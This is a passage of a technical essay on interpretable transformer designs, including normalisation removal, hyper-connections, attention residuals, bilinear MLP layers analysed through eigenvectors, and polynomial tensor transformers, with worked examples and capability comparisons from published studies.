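These results may not carry over to current models, most of which use gated MLPs. Doubling a large input to an MLP neuron in GPT-2 roughly doubles its output, but it can quadruple the output of a gated neuron, which multiplies two functions of the input. Without normalisation to control the size of the residual stream, errors could therefore grow much faster from layer to layer. The later conference version of Baroni and colleagues' paper has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

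*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) reports a first test of removing normalisation from models with gated MLPs. The researchers trained models with RMSNorm on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and gradually replaced each normalisation with a fixed scaling during training. At sizes from 1 to 30 million parameters, removing every normalisation except the last raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%. The increase was smallest in the largest model. So gating doesn't rule out removal, but these models are tiny, and the researchers note that they did not test the extreme activations that occur in large language models.

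The last normalisation is the hardest to remove. If two tokens have logits of 4.2 and 2.2 and the first is correct, doubling the final vector doubles both logits. This raises the correct token's probability from 88% to 98% and cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, even though the model has learned nothing about the text. Normalisation cancels this doubling. Without it, training keeps inflating the vector, and Kanavalau and colleagues had to add a penalty that holds its size near a fixed target. They found it more reliable to keep the last normalisation, but it is the one that makes attributions to logits misleading.

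The same penalty seems to prevent the worst failures. When they removed all normalisation from GPT-2 XL, its loss on the unfiltered Pile was 2.65, compared with 130 for Baroni and colleagues' version and 2.47 for the control. Their 30-million-parameter model also generated text 15 to 18% faster with its internal normalisation folded away.

A model with no final normalisation is also easier to prove things about. Its logits are linear in the final vector, so one can calculate exactly how far that vector can move before the prediction can change. If (2, 1) is the difference between two tokens' output weights and the first token's logit is 4.2 higher, each coordinate can move by up to 4.2/(2 + 1) = 1.4 before the order can change. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model of GPT-2 Small's size, which raised its loss by 0.009, though other changes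 had already put its loss 0.063 above an ordinary model's.

### Several streams instead of one

Removing normalisation simplifies the residual stream's effect on the logits, but other recent designs complicate the stream itself to improve capability. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to all of them, with a separate weight for each, and a small matrix mixes the streams between layers. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), four streams lowered the average perplexity of a one-billion-parameter model from 14.23 to 13.83.

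In larger models the mixing can become unstable, because a signal passes through one mixing matrix after another and nothing stops their product from growing. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) reports that the largest amplification reached about 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers then required every mixing matrix to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to one. Such matrices and their products can only average the streams, and the largest amplification fell to about 1.6. It isn't exactly 1 because the procedure that enforces the constraint stops after 20 rounds.

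The constrained version took 6.7% longer to train than the ordinary model and ended with a loss 0.021 lower. It scored 63.4% on MMLU, compared with 59.0% for the ordinary model. DeepSeek has since used the design in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The final streams are still an exact sum, in which each layer's output is multiplied by its write weights and by every later mixing matrix. Suppose there are two streams and a layer writes its output to them with weights 1 and 0.5. The next mixing keeps three quarters of each stream and takes a quarter from the other. The first stream then holds 0.75×1 + 0.25×0.5 = 0.875 of the output and the second holds 0.625. If the model ends by adding the streams, the layer's total weight is 1.5, the same as before the mixing. DeepSeek introduced its constraint for stability, but by preserving this total it also makes each layer's contribution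 easier to calculate.

However, the model computes the weights partly from the current streams, so the sum is exact only for a given input. Removing a part can also change the weights of everything after it, as it can with normalisation. Fixed weights would avoid this but perform slightly worse than input-dependent ones. With two streams, the model in *Hyper-Connections* had a perplexity of 14.85 on one web corpus with fixed weights and 14.79 with input-dependent ones, against 14.91 for the ordinary model. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most existing tools assume a single stream, so they also need rebuilding.

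### Attention over earlier layers

In an ordinary stream, layer 30 can't look up what layer 3 wrote. That output is still in the sum, but *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that the layer has no way to pick it out. Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Chinese model Kimi, lets each layer choose. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets it out, the input to layer l is

a(l) = Σ_i α(l, i) · v(i)

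where v(0) is the embedding and v(i) is the output of layer i. The weights α come from a softmax over the earlier layers. *Meta-Attention* (2026) cites a 1.25-fold advantage in computation and a test at 48 billion parameters. Storing every layer's output takes memory, so a cheaper version adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and attends to the blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large model that uses it.

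Each layer therefore receives an exact weighted sum, and anyone can inspect the weights. But the weights depend on the model's input, and the earlier layers share a fixed total weight, as tokens share a head's attention, so blocking one layer raises the weights of the others. The weights may also be uninformative. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) points out that, with certain parameter values, the released code gives the same weights for any text.

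Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the attention weights become nearly uniform in deep layers, with the largest at about 0.2. They blame this on layers attending to accumulated states, which overlap heavily. Their variant attends only to what each layer added, and it lowered perplexity by 1.7 to 8.2% in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. The variant is also better for attribution, because each term comes from one layer.

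### Keeping token and context streams apart

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, split the residual stream in two to make the model easier to interpret rather than more capable. In their late-fusion design, the token stream holds each token's embedding and never changes. The context stream starts at zero and collects everything attention heads and MLPs write. The heads and MLPs can use both streams as input, but the heads copy information only from the token stream. The model adds the two streams just before the output weights.

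The final vector is thus a sum, as in an ordinary transformer. But here each head adds a weighted average of its own slice of the original embeddings, so its attribution divides exactly among the words in the input. No head can pass on what another head copied, which rules out the virtual heads that multiply the number of paths in attention-only models. A model with six layers of six heads has only 43 terms: 36 heads, six MLPs and the embedding. The MLP terms remain unexplained, the attention patterns still depend on both streams, and a final LayerNorm still divides the sum.

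| Model | Parameters | Loss on TinyStories | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2 million | 1.811 | – |
| Frozen token stream only | 21.2 million | 1.840 | 1.6% |
| Late fusion | 18.5 million | 1.906 | 5.2% |
| Late fusion with separate MLP channels | 13.4 million | 2.102 | 16.0% |

Under the usual scaling exponents, the 5.2% increase in loss would correspond to a compute multiplier of 2.1 to 2.8. That is probably too high, since the late-fusion model has 17% fewer parameters and losses on simple stories fall quickly as models grow. In a companion paper, *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), Kerce and Fox report that their recommended way of limiting the exchange of information between heads raises loss by 2.5%. But their baseline already has separate streams, and in a different experiment in the paper, separating the streams raised loss by about 3%. Together, the two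 increases come to nearly 6%, close to the late-fusion result.

The evidence that the design is easier to understand is weaker than the evidence that it reduces capability. Kerce and Fox tested sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", and measured how much more attention "it" paid to the key than to the box. They then switched off the heads that mainly track word position. The standardised drop in this preference was 0.158 for late fusion and 0.298 for the standard transformer. The abstract instead compares late fusion with the variant that has separate MLP channels, whose drop was a more striking 0.672. But late fusion's preference was very small to begin with, and it fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, or by 86%, while the variant's fell by 66%. The best late-fusion head for matching pronouns to nouns was right 48.3% of the time, against 46.9% for the best head in the standard model.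 The clearest benefit was that the good heads were close together, in the fourth and fifth of the six layers, so a researcher would know where to look.

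## Bilinear layers in place of ordinary MLPs

Attention-only models leave out MLPs, and the designs that simplify the residual stream still treat each MLP as one unexplained term. Both leave a large gap, since MLPs hold most of the weights in a transformer's layers. A bilinear layer is an MLP whose only nonlinearity is multiplying two linear functions of its input. Its output is exactly a sum of products of pairs of inputs, with coefficients that can be calculated from the weights. In small models, bilinear layers perform nearly as well as the MLPs in current use.

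### Why activation functions block an exact sum

A neuron in an ordinary MLP computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs and applies ReLU. With inputs of 3 and −2, it outputs 1. The first input alone would give 3 and the second alone would give 0, so the sum of their separate effects is 2 too high. The correction for the pair is −2, but with inputs of 3 and −5 it is −3. No fixed coefficient gives the right correction for all inputs. A neuron with many inputs generally needs corrections for triples and larger groups too.

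*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) expresses the output of any activation function as the pre-activation times a factor, which for ReLU is 1 or 0. If we knew the factors in advance, the layer would be linear and easy to decompose. But in general the only way to get a factor is to compute the neuron's output and divide it by the pre-activation, which doesn't explain how the layer produced that output. Golden's method of freezing a model stores these factors for one input, so its decomposition is exact only for that input. In a bilinear layer, the factor is a linear function of the input, and its coefficients are in the weights.

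### Four kinds of layer

Gated layers compute two pre-activations, a and b, for each neuron and multiply b by a function of a. Gated layers differ only in that function. The table shows what each kind of neuron outputs for two pairs of a and b values. It includes an ordinary ReLU neuron, which has only a, for comparison.

| Layer | Neuron's output | a = 2, b = 3 | a = −2, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
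| ReLU MLP | max(0, a) | 2 | 0 |
| ReGLU | max(0, a) × b | 6 | 0 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(a) × b | 5.28 | −0.72 |
| Bilinear | a × b | 6 | −6 |

As in an ordinary MLP, another matrix maps the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. Most leading language models now use SwiGLU or a close relative. A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the Swish function. The two give similar results when a is large and positive, but when a is negative, SwiGLU nearly switches the neuron off, while the bilinear neuron can produce a large output of the opposite sign.

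### From weights to eigenvectors

Write a bilinear neuron's two pre-activations as w·x and v·x, where x is the layer's input. Multiplying them out gives

(w·x)(v·x) = Σ_i Σ_j w_i v_j x_i x_j

The coefficients w_i v_j form a square table called the neuron's interaction matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of inputs affects the output. Stacking these matrices for all neurons gives a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, that describes the whole layer.

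Usually we want to explain one particular effect of the layer, such as its direct contribution to a token's logit. We then weight each neuron's table by how much that neuron contributes to the effect, and add the tables into one matrix Q. The effect equals xᵀQx, which is shorthand for the sum of Q_ij x_i x_j over all pairs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, simplify this sum in two steps:

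1. Since x_i x_j is the same as x_j x_i, only the total of Q_ij and Q_ji matters. Replacing both with their average makes Q symmetric without changing any output.
2. Every real symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors e_k, each of length one, with real eigenvalues λ_k. Written in terms of these, the effect is Σ_k λ_k (e_k·x)².

Each term is the input's squared component along a fixed direction, multiplied by a fixed eigenvalue. The eigenvalue's sign determines whether the term can only raise the output or only lower it. The sum is exact for every input, so a bilinear layer has weight-level exactness.

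Take the simplest case, g(x) = x1 × x2. Its interaction matrix has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. Averaging gives a matrix with 0.5 in both off-diagonal places. Its eigenvalues are 0.5, along (1, 1)/√2, and −0.5, along (1, −1)/√2. The output is therefore

g(x) = 0.5 × (x1 + x2)²/2 − 0.5 × (x1 − x2)²/2

At x = (3, 2), the terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6. The formula does not have to be rederived for x = (3, −2), where it gives 0.25 and −6.25, which sum to −6.

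This decomposition also avoids two difficulties that came up earlier. Rotating the residual stream changes how a logit splits by coordinate, but it also rotates the eigenvectors, so the terms keep their values. If RMSNorm divides the layer's input by r, it divides every term by r², which leaves their proportions unchanged. However, removing part of the input still changes r.

With a residual stream of 512 numbers, each effect is a sum of up to 512 terms, each involving a vector of 512 numbers. The decomposition is short only if most eigenvalues are close to zero, in which case one can keep the few largest and treat the rest as an unexplained remainder. Eigenvectors give the best approximation to Q for any given number of terms, and standard software finds them quickly. Finding the shortest exact sum of simple terms for the whole tensor, covering all outputs at once, is much harder. *Tensor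 Methods for Language Models*, a survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), notes that even computing the number of terms in such a sum is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### Dividing credit within a pair

Most people who ask for an attribution want to know how much each input mattered, but the exact terms of a bilinear layer belong to pairs of inputs. In the example, x1 and x2 together produce the output of 6. Setting either one to zero removes all of it, so the two removal effects add up to 12. The eigenvectors don't give a contribution for each input either, since they assign 6.25 to the sum of the inputs and −0.25 to their difference.

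Dividing the 6 between the two inputs requires a further convention. The Shapley value, the idea behind SHAP, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be switched on. If "off" means zero, each input gets 3. If "off" means 1, the output rises by 5, from 1 to 6, with 3 going to the first input and 2 to the second. Both divisions add up exactly, and nothing in the weights favours either. The interaction matrix shows that the layer multiplies the two inputs, which is more informative than any pair of scores.

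### Adding bilinear layers to the path expansion

Sharkey used the pairwise form to extend Elhage and colleagues' path expansion to a one-layer transformer with an MLP. The MLP's input is the sum of the embedding and the heads' outputs, and the MLP multiplies each part of that sum by itself and by every other part. With 12 heads, the sum has 13 parts, which form 91 distinct pairs. Adding the 13 terms that bypass the MLP gives 104 terms. The expansion is still exact only for a given input, because the attention weights depend on the input, and it leaves out normalisation.

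A network may represent far more features than it has neurons, perhaps too many for anyone to list. Sharkey hoped that this form would help with that problem. If each layer builds its features by multiplying pairs of simpler ones, researchers might understand the rule for building them without examining every feature. But they would need to find simple, meaningful inputs to the rule, which the weights alone may not reveal.

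### Reading image classifiers from their weights

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small image classifiers with a single bilinear layer, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). For each class, they computed the eigenvectors behind its logit and displayed them as images.

Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and many of the leading eigenvectors looked meaningful. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions. The next two responded to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors responded to signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. For trousers, an important eigenvector responded to the gap between the legs. Models trained from different random starting points had similar top eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity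 of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

Keeping only a few eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported a drop of less than 1% with ten eigenvectors per digit.

The eigenvectors also showed how the models could fail. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors focused on odd pixels near the edge of the image, a sign that the model had memorised accidents of its training data. Pearce and colleagues used this to design faint patterns that made a model misread digits when added to the images. One set of patterns altered only edge pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of images. The patterns, which the researchers calculated from the weights without running the model, reduced accuracy far more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled. This is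 good evidence that the eigenvectors actually describe what the model does.

Some eigenvectors had no clear meaning. For the digit 1, *Weight-based Decomposition* describes a leading positive eigenvector that responded most strongly to images of the digit 4. A negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels this response, since a 4 has such a line and a 1 doesn't. Someone who looked only at the largest term would conclude that the model confuses the two digits. Squaring also hides the sign of the match, so one eigenvector can represent two opposite patterns, such as 1s that slant left and 1s that slant right.

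### Recovering a hidden rule

A stricter test is whether the method can recover a known rule. Pearce and colleagues took one from a puzzle that Casper set for interpretability researchers in 2023. Under this rule, a network labels an image "true" if it closely resembles a certain picture of a 1, or the negative of that picture, and "false" otherwise. Other researchers had worked out the rule from the puzzle's original network, but they needed several methods, the training data and a hint.

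Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was large, and its eigenvector was a picture of the hidden 1. The other eigenvalues were close to zero. An image and its negative match the eigenvector with opposite signs, but squaring removes the sign, so both give the same result, which explains the other half of the rule.

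The task suits the method unusually well, though. The rule is roughly the square of a similarity, which a single eigenvector can compute. A rule with a different form might have been spread over many terms. The network also needed biases, constants added to each pre-activation, to learn how similar an image had to be. The method handles biases by treating the constant 1 as an extra input, so some of the products of input pairs reduce to single inputs or constants. The other models in the paper have no biases, and Pearce and colleagues found that leaving them out did no harm.

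### A negation circuit in a language model

In a one-layer image classifier, the outputs to explain are the class logits, and the eigenvectors can be viewed as images. Neither is true of a middle layer in a language model, so Pearce and colleagues took their inputs and outputs from sparse autoencoders, which they trained separately on the activations entering and leaving the MLPs. They trained the language model, which had six layers and about 33 million parameters, on TinyStories.

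They found a small circuit in its fourth layer that handles negation. When the context favours words like "bad" and the current word is "not", the circuit makes words like "good" more likely. The interaction matrix shows that it works like an AND gate. Features for negative sentiment have strong positive interactions with features for negation, but neither kind has much effect alone.

This is close to the product x1 × x2, because the two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. In the earlier example, let x1 be negative sentiment and x2 be negation. At (3, 0), the two terms are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel. At (3, 2), they are 6.25 and −0.25, so the output is 6. In the real model, the output from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of the circuit's main output feature, and 0.76 at high activations.

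In this result, only the arithmetic that connects given inputs to a given output is exact. The names "negation" and "negative sentiment" come from the autoencoders, which are approximate and depend on the text used to train them. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say they picked the circuit as a favourable example.

A broader check covered three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On inputs where an output feature was active, the correlation between a single eigenvector's prediction and the feature's activation averaged about 0.65 across many features. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variation, so much of it often remains unexplained.

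That remainder depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Pearce and colleagues trained autoencoders for different lengths of time on the same layer and approximated each feature with two eigenvectors. When training was 16 times longer than the shortest run, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. How simple the same weights look can therefore depend on which features a researcher uses them to explain. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) tests autoencoders with quadratic features, whose shapes researchers can study from the autoencoder's weights. The autoencoders recovered stable groups of directions, but the individual features within those groups were inconsistent.

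These analyses treat one layer at a time. Stacking bilinear layers multiplies the number of terms, and attention between them brings back a nonlinear step.

### What the missing activation function costs

Most of the benefit of gated layers seems to come from the multiplication, which bilinear layers keep. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared gated layers, including bilinear ones, with ordinary MLPs in models that learn to fill gaps in web text. Gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut their neurons by a third to keep parameters and computation equal. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test at the same model size, 223 million parameters.

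| Layer | Loss in 2020 | Loss in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.789 |

Replacing ReLU with a bilinear layer gives 71% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU in the first comparison and 82% in the second. The bilinear layers' loss is 0.7% and 0.5% higher than SwiGLU's. At the usual scaling exponents, closing those gaps would take about 12 to 16% and 8 to 11% more computation, though those exponents come from models that predict the next token. The second comparison is not fully independent, since Shazeer co-authored it and helped write the software.

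Researchers still don't fully understand why multiplication helps. Shazeer offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (Queiruga, 2026) proposes one. A ReLU network fits a curve with straight segments, while a gated network can fit it with pieces of parabolas. For smooth functions of one variable, doubling the number of parameters cuts the error to a quarter with ReLU and to an eighth with gating. Queiruga tested this only on small problems, and on one of them, predicting Californian house prices, adding parameters reduced the error no faster with gating than with ReLU.

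This argument relies on both the multiplication and a gate that switches neurons on in different places, so it also suggests that bilinear layers lose flexibility by dropping the gate. A single bilinear layer with one input can only compute one parabola, however many neurons it has. A bilinear network has to gain flexibility by stacking layers, which makes the whole network harder to decompose.

### Data and time

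Pearce and colleagues measured how bilinear layers affect capability on TinyStories, using six-layer models of about 30 million parameters. They compared layer types after the same number of epochs (passes through the training data) and after the same training time.

| Layer | Loss at equal epochs | Loss at equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.321 | 1.336 |

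SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. Under the usual scaling-law exponents, closing a 1.2% gap in loss would take 20 to 27% more computation. The difference here is much smaller, probably because losses on simple stories fall quickly with more training. The 6% could be too low if the researchers measured it from a single training curve, because the falling learning rate makes the loss drop faster again near the end of a run.

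At equal training time, the difference almost disappears, because the bilinear model skips the activation function and so trains faster. This speed advantage may not last in larger models. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025), leaving out Swish saved 12% of the time in a small layer but only 2% in the largest tested. As layers get wider, matrix multiplication takes up much more computation relative to the activation function. Pearce and colleagues also note that more efficient software could remove the speed advantage. The 6% difference is therefore a better guide to the bilinear model's disadvantage than the near-tie at equal training time.

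Abohwo and Mosen also compared bilinear and SwiGLU versions of a tiny four-layer model trained on TinyStories. The bilinear version had a loss of 1.9065 and the SwiGLU version 1.9042, a difference of 0.1%. On the image dataset MNIST, both reached 97.8% accuracy, although the bilinear network's loss was about twice as high. On Fashion-MNIST, another image dataset, the bilinear network reached 84.6% accuracy and SwiGLU 86.8%.

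They tried to close such gaps with a new activation function that is nearly linear for small values and shrinks large ones. The layer with this function had the lowest loss in their TinyStories test, at 1.9020, and its leading eigenvectors on images were almost the same as a bilinear layer's. But the layer is no longer quadratic, so the eigenvectors describe it only approximately. For example, a neuron with pre-activations of 3 and 2 outputs about 3.0 instead of a bilinear layer's 6, and one with 3 and 4 outputs about 4.0 instead of 12.

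### Larger models

There is little evidence above a few hundred million parameters. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained models of about 500 million parameters on web text and found that those with bilinear layers and those with SwiGLU layers needed about the same amount of data to reach a loss of 3.0. Riggs took the training settings from a project tuned for another design and did not search for better ones, so he could have missed a small difference in either direction.

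A comparison of other activation functions suggests that small gaps can widen with scale. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, tested SwiGLU against squared ReLU, which squares positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero. SwiGLU's training loss was 0.42% lower in a model with one billion parameters and 0.99% lower in a model with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. They estimate that a 1% difference in loss could speed up pretraining by 20 to 25%, or 15 to 20% after allowing for SwiGLU's slower operation. They did not test bilinear layers, which may behave differently, but a gap of 0.5 to 0.7% at 223 million parameters is still weak evidence about the gap in a model a hundred times larger.

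### Converting an existing model

Developers may be able to convert a SwiGLU model into a bilinear one instead of training from scratch. Swish can be written as x × sigmoid(βx), and SwiGLU models normally use β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always one half, so Swish becomes x/2 and the layer is bilinear. Developers can therefore remove the nonlinearity gradually by lowering β from 1 to 0 while the model continues to train, much as Heimersheim gradually removed normalisation.

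Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. They reduced β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained the model on another 280 million. This took one GPU and about 0.013% of the 3 trillion tokens used in the original training. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with β unchanged.

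If the unchanged copy's loss were 2.5, the gap would be 2%, equivalent to 34 to 49% more training computation at the usual exponents. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule for reducing β. They measured loss but not benchmark scores, and they studied eigenvectors only in the smaller models they had trained as bilinear from the start.

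## Transformers made only of polynomial operations

A bilinear layer can be decomposed exactly from its weights, but a transformer with bilinear layers still has softmax in its attention heads. Softmax divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials over the whole context, and no finite table of coefficients can reproduce this. A tensor transformer replaces softmax with multiplication. Almost every step then only adds or multiplies numbers, so the whole model is close to a single polynomial whose coefficients follow from the weights. The design is named after the tensors that hold these coefficients.

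Ordinary transformers can take a similar form, but like Golden's frozen models, the result is exact for only one input at a time. *TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire transformer, including its activation functions and normalisation, as one tensor that changes with the input.

### Multiplying two attention scores

An ordinary head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector, from the present token, and a key vector, from the earlier one. Bilinear attention computes two such scores with separate query and key matrices, and uses their product as the attention weight:

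output(i) = Σ_j (q1(i)·k1(j)) × (q2(i)·k2(j)) × v(j)

Here v(j) is what the head copies from position j. Squaring a single score would also give a polynomial, but two sets of matrices are more expressive.

These weights don't have to sum to one, so raising one token's weight doesn't lower the others. In the earlier softmax example, a head that attended to "keep" added 2.64 to the logit of "mind", but only 0.35 once a third token reduced the weight on "keep". If a bilinear head gives "keep" scores of 2 and 0.4, the attention weight is their product, 0.8. With the same OV entry of 3, the head adds 2.4 to the logit of "mind", whatever else the text contains.

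Without normalisation, a one-layer attention-only model of this kind is exactly a sum of skip-trigrams, with one fixed coefficient for each combination of earlier token, present token, next token and distance. It therefore can't learn the rule described earlier, "yes" after AC or BD and "no" after AD or BC, which a single softmax layer can learn. To learn it, the model needs a bilinear MLP or a second attention layer to multiply the information about A or B by the information about C or D.

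### A limit on rank and a gain in speed

The product of two dot products equals one dot product of longer vectors. For example, if q1 = (1, 2), q2 = (3, 1), k1 = (2, 1) and k2 = (1, 2), the scores q1·k1 and q2·k2 are 4 and 5, and their product is 20. Multiplying every entry of q1 by every entry of q2 gives (3, 1, 6, 2), and doing the same with the keys gives (2, 4, 1, 2). The dot product of these longer vectors is 6 + 4 + 6 + 4, which is also 20.

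For a text of n tokens, the attention weights form an n-by-n matrix. If each query has d numbers, the longer vectors have d². The rank of the matrix (the number of independent rows) is therefore at most d² before the model masks out later tokens, whereas a softmax matrix can have rank n. With d = 128, a typical size in large models, the limit is 16,384, which has no effect on texts with fewer tokens.

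Bilinear attention is also less selective on short texts. If two tokens have scores of 8 and 2, softmax gives the first about 400 times the weight of the second, while squaring the scores gives it 16 times. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs's post testing these models, describes the difference in terms of kernels, functions that measure similarity. Softmax approximates a Gaussian kernel, which can be used to approximate any continuous function, while bilinear attention is a polynomial kernel of degree two.

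The longer vectors also allow faster calculation on long inputs. An ordinary head compares every token with every other, which takes about n² × d operations. A bilinear head can instead multiply the long key vectors by the values first, add up the results, and apply each long query to the total. This takes about n × d³ operations, which is fewer when n is greater than d². For d = 128, the crossover is 16,384 tokens. The post gives 1,600, but this is a slip, since its own formula gives 16,384. At a million tokens, the second method takes about 61 times fewer operations.

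The running total for each head holds 128³ numbers, or about 2.1 million, however long the text is. An ordinary head stores that many numbers for the keys and values of 8,192 tokens. These are counts of operations and stored numbers, and actual speeds may be lower than expected. Tarasov and colleagues note that language models compressed with tensor methods rarely become faster in proportion to the number of parameters removed.

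### What is still not a polynomial

Doubling the input to bilinear attention multiplies its output by 32, compared with 4 for a bilinear layer, so tensor transformers need normalisation to train stably. But normalisation that divides by a quantity that depends on the input is not a polynomial operation.

Some of this division does little harm. RMSNorm before a bilinear layer divides the layer's output by the mean of the squared inputs, which is a quadratic polynomial, so the result is a ratio of two polynomials. Riggs regards RMSNorm as compatible with the tensor form. But his models also normalise each query and key before computing the scores, which gives every pair of tokens its own divisor involving square roots. He concedes that this small part of the model doesn't fit the tensor form.

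Smaller models have avoided the problem. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer that normalises only once, just before the output weights, by dividing all the vectors in a text by a single number computed from the first token's vector. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that divide by an average size, which becomes a constant after training and is folded into the weights. Those classifiers are exact polynomials up to their final softmax. The evidence about capability in large language models comes from Riggs's models, which are not exact polynomials.

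### The comparison at 500 million parameters

Riggs found bilinear and SwiGLU layers about equal as part of a larger comparison in early 2026. The comparison covered four models, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention, all trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The model with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of text than the standard model to reach the target loss, and nearly all of the difference came from attention.

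The 4% figure probably understates the extra computation. Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which made the model about 10% larger. By the usual estimate, compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the bilinear model used about 1.10 × 1.04, or 1.14, times as much. A standard model as large as the bilinear one might also have reached the target loss in fewer batches, which would widen the gap at equal parameters.

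Riggs tried differential attention as a fairer baseline, since it is a published design that also uses extra query and key matrices. Its developers claimed it needed about 36% fewer training tokens than an ordinary transformer, but in Riggs's setup it did about 100% worse. He suspected that the model's size, the training settings or a bug was responsible. If his setup could hurt one unfamiliar kind of attention that much, it could also have made bilinear attention a few percent worse.

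The training settings were borrowed from a project called modded-nanoGPT and suit softmax models of about GPT-2's size. When Riggs first tried models of roughly GPT-2 Small's size, the polynomial versions did much worse than the standard one. Riggs thinks the gap was wider at this smaller size because the settings favoured softmax there, rather than because the design improves with scale. He did not fit a scaling law, and results from two sizes with untuned settings can't show how the gap will change in larger models.

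Training time is also hard to compare. Softmax attention ran much faster because it had specialised GPU code and bilinear attention did not, so Riggs assumed that each training step would take equally long with equally good software. His estimate for the design ranges from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention. He later said that tensor transformers are, conservatively, 90% as efficient as normal ones.

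### How the degree grows

Researchers can use the exact form of a bilinear layer to predict how its output will change when they change its input, which an ordinary attribution may fail to do. For example, a layer that computes x1 × x2 outputs 6 at x = (3, 2). Adding the vector (1, 1) to the input raises the output to 12. Of this increase, 5 comes from multiplying the added vector with the original input and 1 from multiplying the added vector with itself. The second amount depends only on the weights and the added vector, so researchers can calculate it without knowing the original input.

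In a deep model, the next layer multiplies these terms again. If one layer computes x1² and x2² and the next multiplies them, the result is x1²x2², a polynomial of degree four. The degrees of successive layers multiply. A bilinear layer has degree two, and bilinear attention has degree five, because it multiplies two queries, two keys and a value.

| Model | Highest degree |
|---|---|
| One bilinear layer | 2 |
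| Three bilinear layers | 8 |
| Two layers of bilinear attention | 25 |
| Twelve transformer layers, each with both parts | 10^12 |

The residual stream and any biases also add lower-degree terms. For three bilinear layers with 256 inputs, the polynomial has about 5 × 10^14 coefficients for each output, although the network stores fewer than a million weights. Unlike the paths through a softmax model, these terms have the same coefficients for every input, but there are too many to list.

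Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, seems to have run into this problem in 2022, when it tried to separate ordinary networks into terms by degree. It did not publish the work, which came up in the comments on Riggs's post. Riggs replied that the same approach would also fail on tensor transformers, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

### Compressing the polynomial without writing it out

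Many properties of the full tensor can be calculated from the much smaller arrays for each layer. Dooms and colleagues used this to find out which internal directions matter most to a deep bilinear network's output:

1. Starting from the input, they rewrote each layer so that its directions were perpendicular, and moved whatever was left over into the next layer. This changes the weights but not the function.
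2. At each connection between layers, they ranked the directions by their importance to the network as a whole.
3. They deleted the least important directions.

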